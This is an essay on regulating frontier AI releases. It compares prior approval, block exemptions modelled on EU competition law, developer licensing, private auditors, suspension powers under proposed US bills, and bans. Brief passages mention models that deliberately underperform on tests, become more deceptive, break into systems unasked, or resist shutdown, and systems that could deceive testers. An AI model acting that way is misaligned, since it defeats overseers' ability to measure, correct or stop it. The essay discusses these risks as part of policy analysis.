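California's criteria are public, but much of the certainty they offer comes from the fact that the law sets no limit on acceptable risk for a developer to misjudge. A developer can be fairly confident that it has published a safety framework and filed its reports on time. New York dropped a ban on "unreasonable risk" from its act. The ban would have protected the public more but left developers less certain, because no court has decided what level of risk from a frontier model is unreasonable.

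Even so, a developer can end up in a dispute over the wording of its own framework, as OpenAI did when The Midas Project accused it of ignoring its commitments. The set of developers that California's law covers may also change, because from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine it.

The EU's AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice to show compliance until formal European standards are ready. The Commission endorsed the code in August 2025, so a developer that follows it has good reason to expect the AI Office to accept its methods. But the code leaves the developer to define which risks are acceptable, and the Commission can disagree. Following the code also does not give the developer a legal presumption of compliance, which the formal standards will provide for the duties they cover.

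| Regime | Are the criteria known? | Does an answer come in time? | Whom does it bind? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Not publicly | Early access lasts up to 30 days, but officials have no deadline for a decision | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | The government can restrict the model after release |
| California | Yes for the duties; the developer sets its own risk limits | The developer answers for itself | Nobody; the attorney general can disagree | Until the developer changes its framework or the state changes the law |
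| EU AI Act, following the code | Yes, in broad terms | The developer answers for itself | Nobody, though the Commission has endorsed the code | Until formal standards replace the code |
| China, new public model | Largely | Officials can hold the filing back | The regulator accepts the filing but can still order corrections | Until the regulator suspends the service |

### Does approval give more certainty than self-assessment?

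Merger control shows that prior approval can give companies a great deal of certainty. But under Regulation 17, notification gave most companies less certainty than they have had under self-assessment since 2004. The difference is that the merger rules guarantee a timely final decision, whereas few companies ever received the final decision that Regulation 17 offered.

Approval would also be useful only briefly for AI models. The chemical companies might run their plant for 20 years, so a ten-year exemption would have been worth some delay. Ball points out that AI developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. If a model earns most of its money in six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of that time. The developer then has to apply again for the next model, unless the approval also covers successors.

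Self-assessment gives little certainty about a new kind of danger, because there are no decided cases or settled guidelines. The developer of the first model with an alarming ability might therefore want an official answer, even if it means a delay. But officials have no such cases or guidelines either. If they approve the model and then learn something worrying, they will want to change their minds, as they did with Fable 5 after testing it with Anthropic. An authority that knows little about a risk cannot sensibly promise that its approval will last. It can still commit to a deadline, written reasons and published grounds for withdrawing an approval, because none of these requires knowing in advance how dangerous the model is.

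## How to define a category that needs no approval

An authority can settle many cases at once by publishing a category of releases that need no approval. A category that is too narrow hardly shortens the queue, while one that is too wide lets dangerous models reach the public without review by anyone outside the company. The EU has exempted categories of agreements from individual approval since the 1960s, and in 1999 it changed how it defines those categories.

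### The parts of a block exemption

By 1965 the Commission was receiving more notifications than it could handle. In *Regulation No 19/65/EEC of the Council* (1965), the Council of the European Economic Community let the Commission exempt whole categories of agreements, but only "after sufficient experience has been gained in the light of individual decisions". The Commission therefore had to judge individual agreements of a given kind before it could exempt them as a category. It also had to publish a draft of each exemption, give outsiders at least a month to comment, and limit the exemption to a fixed period.

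The current exemption for vertical agreements shows how this works. A vertical agreement is one between companies at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and a shop. Suppose a bicycle maker with 20% of its market signs a contract with a chain of shops that buys 10% of the bicycles sold to retailers, and the chain promises to sell no other brand for four years. The contract qualifies for the exemption under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* because neither company's share exceeds 30% and the promise lasts no more than five years.

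If the promise lasted seven years, it would lose its protection, but the rest of the contract could remain protected. If the contract set a minimum price for the bicycles in the shops, the whole contract would lose protection, however small the companies were. Minimum prices are one of several "hardcore" restrictions, which also include preventing a shop from selling effectively online and dividing up territories too strictly.

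A restriction agreed between a small manufacturer and a small retailer does little harm because customers can go elsewhere. Whether they can is harder to measure than market share, so the 30% ceiling serves as a rough guide. Companies work out their shares from the previous year's figures. If the bicycle maker grows past 30%, it keeps the exemption for two calendar years after the year in which it did so. After that, the contract may still be lawful, but the companies have to assess it themselves.

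A company's market share depends on how it defines the market. A maker of folding bicycles might have 5% of all bicycle sales and 45% of folding bicycle sales, so its lawyers will prefer the broader definition.

The Commission or a national authority can withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, but it must prove that the agreement restricts competition and fails at least one of the four conditions in Article 101(3). Normally the company has to prove that its agreement meets all four. The Commission has rarely used this power. In 1992 it withdrew an exemption from Langnese-Iglo, a German ice cream maker whose contracts with shops resembled Schöller's.

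It can also end the exemption for a whole market, with at least six months' notice, if similar restrictions cover more than half of that market. Hundreds of exclusive contracts together may leave a new bicycle maker with no shops to sell through, even though any one of them alone would leave it plenty.

The exemption expires on 31 May 2034, twelve years after it began, so the Commission will have to reconsider the rule even if nobody complains. Earlier expiry dates led to changes in the rule. In 2010 the Commission began counting the market shares of both the supplier and the buyer, because large retailers had become more powerful, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023). In 2022 it narrowed the exemption for some manufacturers that compete with their own retailers, and widened it for certain limits on online selling, as Agence Europe reported. Companies whose existing contracts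 no longer qualified had a year to adapt.

### Why the EU abandoned lists of permitted clauses

The exemptions of the 1980s for exclusive distribution, exclusive purchasing and franchising listed both the clauses a contract could contain and those it could not. They also did not cover agreements about services, agreements among three or more companies, or arrangements under which a manufacturer supplies only approved shops. Many harmless contracts therefore still needed individual examination.

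*Council Regulation (EC) No 1215/1999* (Council of the European Union, 1999) acknowledged that people generally found this approach "over rigid" when distribution was changing so quickly. It allowed the Commission to exempt all types of vertical agreements, as long as it set limits such as a market-share ceiling and excluded the most harmful restrictions. Companies could then include clauses that regulators had not anticipated.

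AI changes faster than distribution does, which is a strong argument against listing permitted changes to a model. A list from 2024 would omit training methods that developers invented in 2025. But a list of forbidden features protects only against dangers its drafters foresaw. If the Commission overlooks a harmful clause in distribution agreements, customers pay too much until it amends the rule. An overlooked danger in a model with published weights could do lasting damage before anyone amends the rule. A list of permitted cases is therefore safer for weight releases, despite its rigidity, while the 1999 method of listing forbidden features is a reasonable risk for models that developers can switch off.

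### Carrying the five parts over to AI

Experience with individual cases is the hardest part to reproduce. In the earlier example where each harmful release costs €100 million, prior review was worthwhile if more than about five releases in 1,000 were harmful. Before exempting a category, an authority would want to know that its rate was lower. If the authority reviews *n* releases of that kind and finds none harmful, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r* once

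*(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05*

For a rate of five in 1,000, *n* is about 600. The US testing centre completes perhaps two evaluations a month, so 600 would take it 25 years, even if it never missed a harmful model. If a harmful release would cost €10 billion, the break-even rate is about one in 18,000, and the authority would need about 54,000 reviews.

An authority would have to study a smaller number of cases closely enough to understand why a certain kind of release is safe, because it won't get that much experience by counting cases. This is closer to what the Commission did, since it exempted agreements based on an economic argument about market power rather than a count of harmless contracts.

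A ceiling for AI could limit computing power or test scores. Market share has an advantage over both because it is relative. A company with 30% of a market will have roughly the same power over its customers in 2034 as in 2022, but a training run of a given size will produce a much more capable model in 2034 than it did in 2022.

The equivalent of hardcore restrictions would be changes that end the exemption regardless of test scores, such as publishing the weights, giving the model new tools or removing safeguards.

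Withdrawing an exemption would have to be faster than in competition law, where the authority must prove its case first. An AI authority could suspend the exemption immediately and then have a short period to justify the decision.

The exemption would also have to expire much sooner. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in June 2026 that a safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September. A three-month exemption would be of little use to a developer planning a product, so a year may be a tolerable compromise if the authority can withdraw the exemption early.

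### Four possible categories

| Category | What someone has to measure | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Models below a computing threshold | The number of operations used in training | The developer, from its records of chips and running time |
| Models no more capable than one already in wide use | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities, compared with a named reference model | The developer or an outside evaluator, using tests the authority has chosen |
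| Minor updates | Changes in scores, tools and safeguards since an earlier version | The developer, which has both versions before release |
| Restricted uses | Who uses the model, and for what | The developer, through customer checks and logs |

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

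Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from.

A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and will drop below the EU's threshold in the fourth. Ball makes the same argument and applies it to Mythos. An authority could halve its threshold every year, but it would cover more and more small developers, including many whose models are harmless.

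A developer could also stay below a threshold by training a model in stages, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one. The authority would therefore need to include the computing power used for the earlier stages and the larger model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the number.

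The case for the second category is that a new model adds little danger if people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. Anthropic argued along these lines in June, when it pointed out that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable. The argument depends on the reference model being safe enough to release. If officials later decide it was not, every model they exempted by comparison should lose its exemption as well.

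Equally capable models can also pose different levels of danger. Two models with the same hacking score may differ greatly in how often they break into systems that nobody asked them to attack. The reference model may run on monitored servers, while the developer of the new one plans to publish its weights. And a model that recognises tests may score lower than it could, in which case the developer's honest report understates the model's ability.

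This category can drift as well. Suppose the tests cannot detect a difference of less than 3%, and each exempted model can serve as the reference for the next. After ten generations, ability could rise by a third, though no model was measurably better than the one before it. The authority can prevent this by accepting as references only models it has reviewed itself.

Minor updates can quickly add up to a large change because they are so frequent. If a rule exempts monthly updates that each raise scores by up to 2%, scores can rise by 27% in a year without approval. A better rule would compare each update with the last version the authority reviewed. With a total allowance of 5%, the third 2% update would need approval.

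Ball expects that some models' weights will eventually change daily or even continuously, and differently for each user. There would then be no distinct versions to compare, which is one reason he would regulate the developer instead of its models. For now, developers release models with names and version numbers, so an exemption for updates can work.

Legislators can define a category without numbers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act's treatment of high-risk AI systems already on the market when the new duties begin. Most of these systems are exempt from the duties until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The explanatory text first protects systems whose design "remains unchanged" and then removes protection after a "significant change", so a company that makes a small change has to guess which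 sentence applies to it.

Restricting a model's uses leaves its dangerous abilities in place. Suppose a developer offers a model only to accredited hospitals for summarising patient records. This is safe as long as the users are who they claim to be, don't share their access, and can't get round the safeguards. Meta approved researchers individually for LLaMA, and the weights still became public within a week. A restriction is easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's own servers, particularly if it has few customers. The developer can check requests from 50 hospitals for anything odd much more thoroughly than requests from hundreds of millions of people.

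### Open-weight models in the US framework

The US framework reportedly exempts models based on how developers release them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three unnamed people who said the vetting would focus on top products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. Their account does not limit the exemption to open models from American companies.

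There are sensible reasons for leaving open models out of the testing. At the time, they were less capable than the best American closed models, and the administration wanted to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the technology race with China. A voluntary American process also has little influence over Chinese developers. If officials tested only American open models, users could download a Chinese one instead. And if open models acquire a given hacking ability months after closed ones, defenders can use that time to find and fix software flaws.

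The objection is that nobody can recall published weights, so the exemption removes prior review from the releases where later correction is least likely to work. The defenders' head start also helps little against biological weapons, because people cannot patch their bodies as they patch software.

If open models are exempt because they are less capable, a capability ceiling would exempt them for exactly as long as that remains true. An exemption for all open weights would still cover an open model that matched Mythos. The unpublished framework may contain a limit that prevents this, but a developer deciding whether to publish its weights cannot check.

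### Self-exemption under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has an exemption that companies apply to themselves, though it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and not the general-purpose models behind them. The act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and imposes strict duties on the companies that supply systems for them, called providers. A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also do at least one of the following:

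1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's judgement unless someone properly reviews the result.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that copies details from CVs into a standard table might qualify for the category that needs no approval, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

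The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent a provider from splitting a ranking tool into several modest components to exempt each one. According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, a system is not exempt if it is part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Freshfields, another law firm, reads the draft as allowing only "genuinely separable components" to remain exempt. The problem resembles that of many small successive updates, except that the small steps here are parts of a product.

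The provider has to document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the registration burden in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The final amendments of July 2026 kept registration but shortened the form. Under the current version of the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, providers must still state what the system is for and which of the four conditions they rely on. They no longer have to summarise why the condition applies or list the member states where they sell the system. Statewatch's *Annex II*, an earlier version of the form, includes both items.

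Dropping the summary of reasons was a small change, but it removed the part of the entry where a competitor or a rejected job applicant might have spotted a weak argument. National authorities can still request the full assessment of any system, though the shorter entries give them less information for choosing which assessments to request. According to the European Commission's *Article 80*, they can reclassify a system and order the provider to comply. The act also provides for fines if a provider misclassified its system to escape the rules.

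This exemption is looser than a block exemption in that it has no numerical ceiling or expiry date. But registration gives officials a list of the companies that have exempted themselves, and the Commission has no such list for agreements. The duties for listed uses begin only on 2 December 2027, so it is too early to know how often providers will misjudge whether they qualify.

### The exemption for modified plants

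The US Department of Agriculture regulates genetically engineered plants that might harm other plants. A rule it issued in May 2020, which a court later struck down, exempted certain modifications that breeders could in principle have achieved by conventional methods. A plant qualified if, for example, the developer had changed a single letter of its DNA or given it a gene already known in that plant's gene pool. Developers could decide for themselves that their plants were exempt. They did not have to register the plants or notify the department, though they could ask it for a letter confirming the exemption.

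The department's argument resembles the case for exempting AI models no more capable than one already in wide use, because both compare a new product with something society already accepts. But the department defined the category by how a developer had changed the plant, not by what the changed plant could do. Altering a single letter of a plant's DNA may have no effect, or it may make the plant resistant to a weedkiller. The effect of a small change to a model's weights can be just as unpredictable.

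Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the whole rule. The judge held that the department had not adequately explained its change of approach, which made the rule "arbitrary and capricious" under American administrative law. The court did not find that any exempt plant had caused harm. The older regulations came back into force.

An American agency that exempted a category of AI models could lose in court in the same way, and developers who had planned their releases around the exemption would need approval again. A requirement for experience like the Council's in 1965 would produce a published record of individual reviews, which the agency could show a judge.

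### Model B under a draft exemption

The developer in the earlier example obtained approval for Model A in the spring and has now trained an update, Model B. Suppose Model A scored 60 out of 100 on a programming test and 40 on a biology test, and Model B scores 62 and 41. After publishing its reviews of earlier updates, the authority has issued this exemption:

1. It covers updates to approved models that run on the developer's own servers, the only kind of update the authority has reviewed.
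2. No score may be more than 5% above that of the last version the authority reviewed.
3. An update loses the exemption if the developer publishes its weights, gives it new tools or weakens its safeguards.
4. The authority can suspend the exemption for any model immediately, but must justify this within 14 days or restore it.
5. The exemption expires after a year. Models already released under it may stay available for three more months while their developers apply for approval.

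The limits for Model B are therefore 63 in programming and 42 in biology, and it appears to pass. But if each test has 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points, and Model B's true programming score could be 65. With 10,000 questions, the margin falls to just under one point, and Model B narrowly passes both tests. The authority should make developers add the margin of error to their scores, which gives them a reason to test more thoroughly. Adding questions works when they are short and written, but it becomes expensive if each item is a simulated break-in that lasts several hours.

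In December the developer finishes Model C, which scores 64 and 41. It is only two points better than Model B at programming, but it exceeds the limit of 63 that comes from Model A, so it needs approval. Model B would also need approval if the developer connected it to a search engine, even with the same scores.

In January a user finds a way round Model B's safeguards, and the authority suspends the exemption. The same day, the developer switches its customers back to Model A, which scores two points lower on programming. The best reason to exempt minor updates first is that an approved version is ready to replace one that fails.

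The exemption would be much less useful if Model B had become more willing to deceive its users. Neither test measures deception, and none of the five conditions requires the developer to look for it after release.

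## Arrangements between a licence and self-assessment

A published exemption frees some releases from approval. A legislature can also keep weaker control over every release by limiting how long officials may take, whom they approve, who does the checking or when they can intervene. The table applies five such designs to Model B, the update that its developer wants to offer from its own servers in the autumn.

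| Design | What it keeps from prior approval | When customers get Model B | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing with a standstill period | Officials see the model before the public does | After a fixed wait, say 30 days | The wait ends, and the developer may release the model at its own risk |
| Approval by default | The same wait, and a decision on which the developer can rely | After 30 days at the latest | The model counts as approved |
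| Approval of the developer | Permission, given to the company instead of the model | The day it is ready | The company's licence covers the release |
| Certification by an accredited private auditor | An outside check before release | When the auditor signs | The auditor's judgement stands |
| Free release with a power to suspend | The power to refuse, but only after release | The day it is ready | The model stays on sale |

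### Putting officials on a deadline

With a standstill period, the developer files its test results on 1 October and may release Model B on 31 October unless officials object. Large American mergers have followed this pattern since the 1970s. The companies file, usually wait 30 days, and may then go ahead unless the government persuades a court to stop them. Officials never have to declare a merger harmless, so most filings take little of their time.

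The trouble usually comes from the deadline. An official who is short of time on day 29 can ask for more data. In American merger cases, such a request often extends the wait by months, because the waiting period ends only some time after the companies have answered. For a developer that earns back much of a model's cost in its first few months, a delay that long is close to a refusal. If the law forbids extensions, officials may have to let a model through before they have finished testing it.

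Under approval by default, an application is approved if the regulator does not respond by the deadline. Model B goes on sale on the same date, but the developer now holds an approval it can cite in its defence if the model proves dangerous. American drug law worked this way until 1962, with a limit of 60 days. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company was still waiting in late 1961, when doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress then required the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug.

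A less stubborn reviewer, or one with twice as many files, could have allowed thalidomide onto the market by failing to object in time. Approval by default therefore depends heavily on having enough staff, which is partly why the Commission rejected it for agreements in 1999. An authority that cannot promise to read every file would do better with a plain standstill, because the developer of a model it had not reviewed at least could not claim that the model had been approved.

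### Approving the developer instead of the model

An authority could license a company after examining its testing, security and management. The company could then release updates such as Model B without further permission, as long as it followed the approved procedures. The licence could also cover models that the company uses only internally, which a check before release would miss.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should at least target companies, specifically those that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. It leaves open how strict the duties should be. American law already supervises firms this way in insurance and finance, where risky products change quickly.

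Their best evidence against regulating by model is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming although it almost certainly fell below that threshold. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and from letting the model compute for longer on each question. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as training, for example whether to include failed runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data.

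Spending is easier to count, but it is also a rough guide to danger. A small company may be able to train a hazardous model cheaply, particularly if it starts from weights that a larger company has published.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, uses both measures. Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report by the time of release and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The other duties depend on size over the previous three years:

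| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Further duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier as well |

Registration under the bill resembles a licence in that a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without it. But the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a developer that files a statement about its owners and contacts and pays a fee. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent $1 billion.

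The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released this 269-page draft for comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

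The July bill confines the ban on state rules to transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but sets no time limit on it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the ban's targets. The bill also omits the whistleblower protections listed in the draft's table of contents. The omission weakens any system of company supervision, because an employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a company is ignoring its own procedures.

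A company-wide licence works badly when a generally careful company produces one dangerous model. The model might pass every approved procedure and still behave in a way that nobody had thought to test. If officials could respond only by withdrawing the licence, they would have to take all the company's products away from hundreds of millions of people, and they would probably hesitate. Officials who license companies therefore also need a separate power over individual models.

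### Private auditors

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposed giving most of the checking to private bodies that the government would license, as it licenses accountants. These bodies could pay experts more than government salary scales allow and buy computing power faster. One might specialise in hacking, another in biology and a third in how developers use AI to automate their own research. Foreign governments might also trust a private body's findings more than the US government's.

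Ball would not necessarily make certificates compulsory. The government could buy only from certified developers or protect them from some lawsuits, and insurers and large corporate customers might insist on a certificate anyway. Ball is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea and calls the certifying bodies independent verification organisations.

Ball considers it a legitimate objection that the auditors would only be checking developers against the developers' own safety frameworks. Ball replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading developers are best placed to write good ones, and that auditors working inside the companies could agree on best practice within a few years. This is a good reason to start with the developers' frameworks, but a weaker reason to expect auditors to raise the standard, since they would depend on a handful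 of clients.

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal standard to apply. At least every six months, a very large developer's verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time on whether the company's precautions are adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard would allow a model with $100 billion in expected benefits to carry a 9% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, because the expected loss is only $90 billion. The people bearing that risk might not receive the benefits.

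If Ball's certificate were compulsory before each release, Model B would have to wait for the auditor. Under the bill, the developer could publish its report and release Model B on 1 October, before the verifier had looked at it. If the verifier later decided that its last favourable assessment was no longer valid because of Model B, it would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The developer would have to describe its response to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill contains no penalty for rejecting them. The bill does require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write rules on when correction is compulsory.

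The biggest weakness of private auditing is that companies choose and pay their auditors. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of about half the plants in the study. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those chosen by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

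Bias would be harder to detect in AI, because two competent verifiers could honestly disagree about whether a model's risks are acceptable. The FRONTIER Act includes part of the Gujarat remedy. Officials could order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, and would write rules on conflicts of interest. But the developer would still choose its verifier. Independent verifiers may also be scarce because the field is small. Contributors and advisers to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the guide to California's law, have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives developers' incident reports.

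Fathom supports the bill largely because the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". This threat matters a great deal, since the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier had a 1% chance each year of missing one, it would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years with a clean record:

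*0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90*

Officials could also revoke a licence before any disaster if they found that the verifier had passed a model that was too dangerous. They would need capable testers of their own to find that out.

### Suspending a model after release

Under the remaining design, the developer releases Model B without asking permission, and officials can order it off the market. The Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 but never published the basis for its power to do so. Two bills introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would put such a power into law. The second, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also require the largest providers to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down.

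| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing ten deaths |
| How long it lasts | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | No limit stated |
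| How the company can challenge it | A hearing with a decision within 30 days; a court only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds | A petition within 48 hours, which counts as refused after five days of silence; a court within 60 days |
| Highest fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Suppose that in January a user finds a way round Model B's safeguards that would help people build a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend Model B at once. The order would normally extend to Model C if the developer had made it by modifying Model B, but not to the older Model A, so customers could go back to it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have to wait, because an unexploited weakness is not one of the listed incidents.

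The main risk of this design is acting too late, and neither bill could bring back weights that had already been published. The AI Kill Switch Act increases the risk by requiring an incident first, and it excludes incidents during "structured testing". In August, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, cited hacks by AI models as a reason for urgency, but OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered them, and the government could answer that models on another company's servers were no longer in a test.

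A suspension can also be mistaken. Courts could not normally review a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, and the controls on Fable lasted only 18 days, so a similar order could end before a judge considered it. A company under such an order would still be better off than Anthropic was in June, because it would receive the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and officials would have to show adequate evidence at a hearing.

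The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not then use export controls for that reason, but they could try to justify them on other grounds, such as foreign access to the technology. The clause might also block some orders under the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills as written. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who should give such an order, what it should shut off and when it is justified. The two bills differ at least on who should give the order and when it is justified.

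Neither bill has become law. In September, *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, showed no action after the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### A stricter gate, or a ban

Many people think all these designs allow too much. A safety group objected that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

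Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. It would outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems that have listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law either. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

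The case for a ban is stronger than its chances of passing suggest. All five designs assume that someone can measure a model's danger or switch the model off in time. Neither safeguard would work against a system that could deceive its testers and resist shutdown, and a fine would be useless after a catastrophe. Prior approval would also fail if the reviewers relied on the same tests, so people who expect such systems soon have good reason to prefer a ban to a licence.

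A ban has to define what it forbids, however, and the libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that this ban would cover systems people already use. An American ban also would not bind developers in other countries.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something between a ban and a licence. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The companies themselves would run the check at each limit.

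OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to measure ability. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words (strictly, tokens) that actually came next the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of one half and one eighth would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

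Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 supports this objection. Reinforcement learning and longer computing time made it much better at mathematics and programming, but neither necessarily improves a model's prediction of ordinary text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable.

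The companies would also have to consider competition law. An agreement to limit their models' abilities would restrict technical development, as the carmakers' diesel exhaust cartel did. The agreement would have a much better purpose than the cartel had, so it might meet the four conditions of Article 101(3), but the companies would have to judge that themselves.

### Which releases could leave the gate first

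A country that starts with prior approval could move toward self-assessment gradually, taking one kind of release at a time through the weaker designs. Minor updates on the developer's own servers are the best ones to move first, since the developer can restore the earlier version if an update is faulty. The developer of Model B might file each update and wait 30 days before releasing it in the first year, then file without waiting in the second, while officials retested a random sample of updates.

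New models could leave prior licensing next if they are no more capable than one officials have already reviewed and also run on the developer's servers. The first model with a new dangerous ability should leave much later. Releases of powerful models' weights should perhaps always require a licence, because officials could not correct a mistake afterwards.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar progression in how precise the law is. The law would start with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe. Regulators would closely monitor how developers applied these principles and urgently build up their own expertise. More specific rules would probably replace the principles over time. The proposal rests on seven assumptions, including that safety practices are still immature, that developers' incentives differ from the public's, and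 that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Anyone who doubts these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

Their proposal suggests that prior approval can end when officials are able to write a rule that names the tests and the acceptable results. A developer cannot reliably assess itself against a duty to be "safe", and an official would struggle to prove that its assessment was wrong. Both could apply the more specific rule. If officials still cannot write one for a kind of release, it is probably too early to stop requiring prior approval for it.

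*Trust but Verify* argues that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait for evidence. It recommends laws that produce evidence in the meantime. Prior review could produce evidence too, if officials recorded what they expected of each model and later compared it with what users found.

### What should bring approval back

The same evidence could justify loosening the rules or tightening them. The figures in this table are only illustrative.

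| Evidence | Reason to loosen | Reason to tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Random retests of exempt releases | None of 60 should have needed approval | Three or more of 60 should have needed it |
| Forecasts made from tests before release | Users find nothing serious that the tests missed | A model causes serious harm in a way the tests missed |
| Unannounced shutdown drills | Developers withdraw a model within an hour | A developer fails a drill or a real withdrawal |
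| The authority's own staff | They complete every planned retest | They fall months behind |

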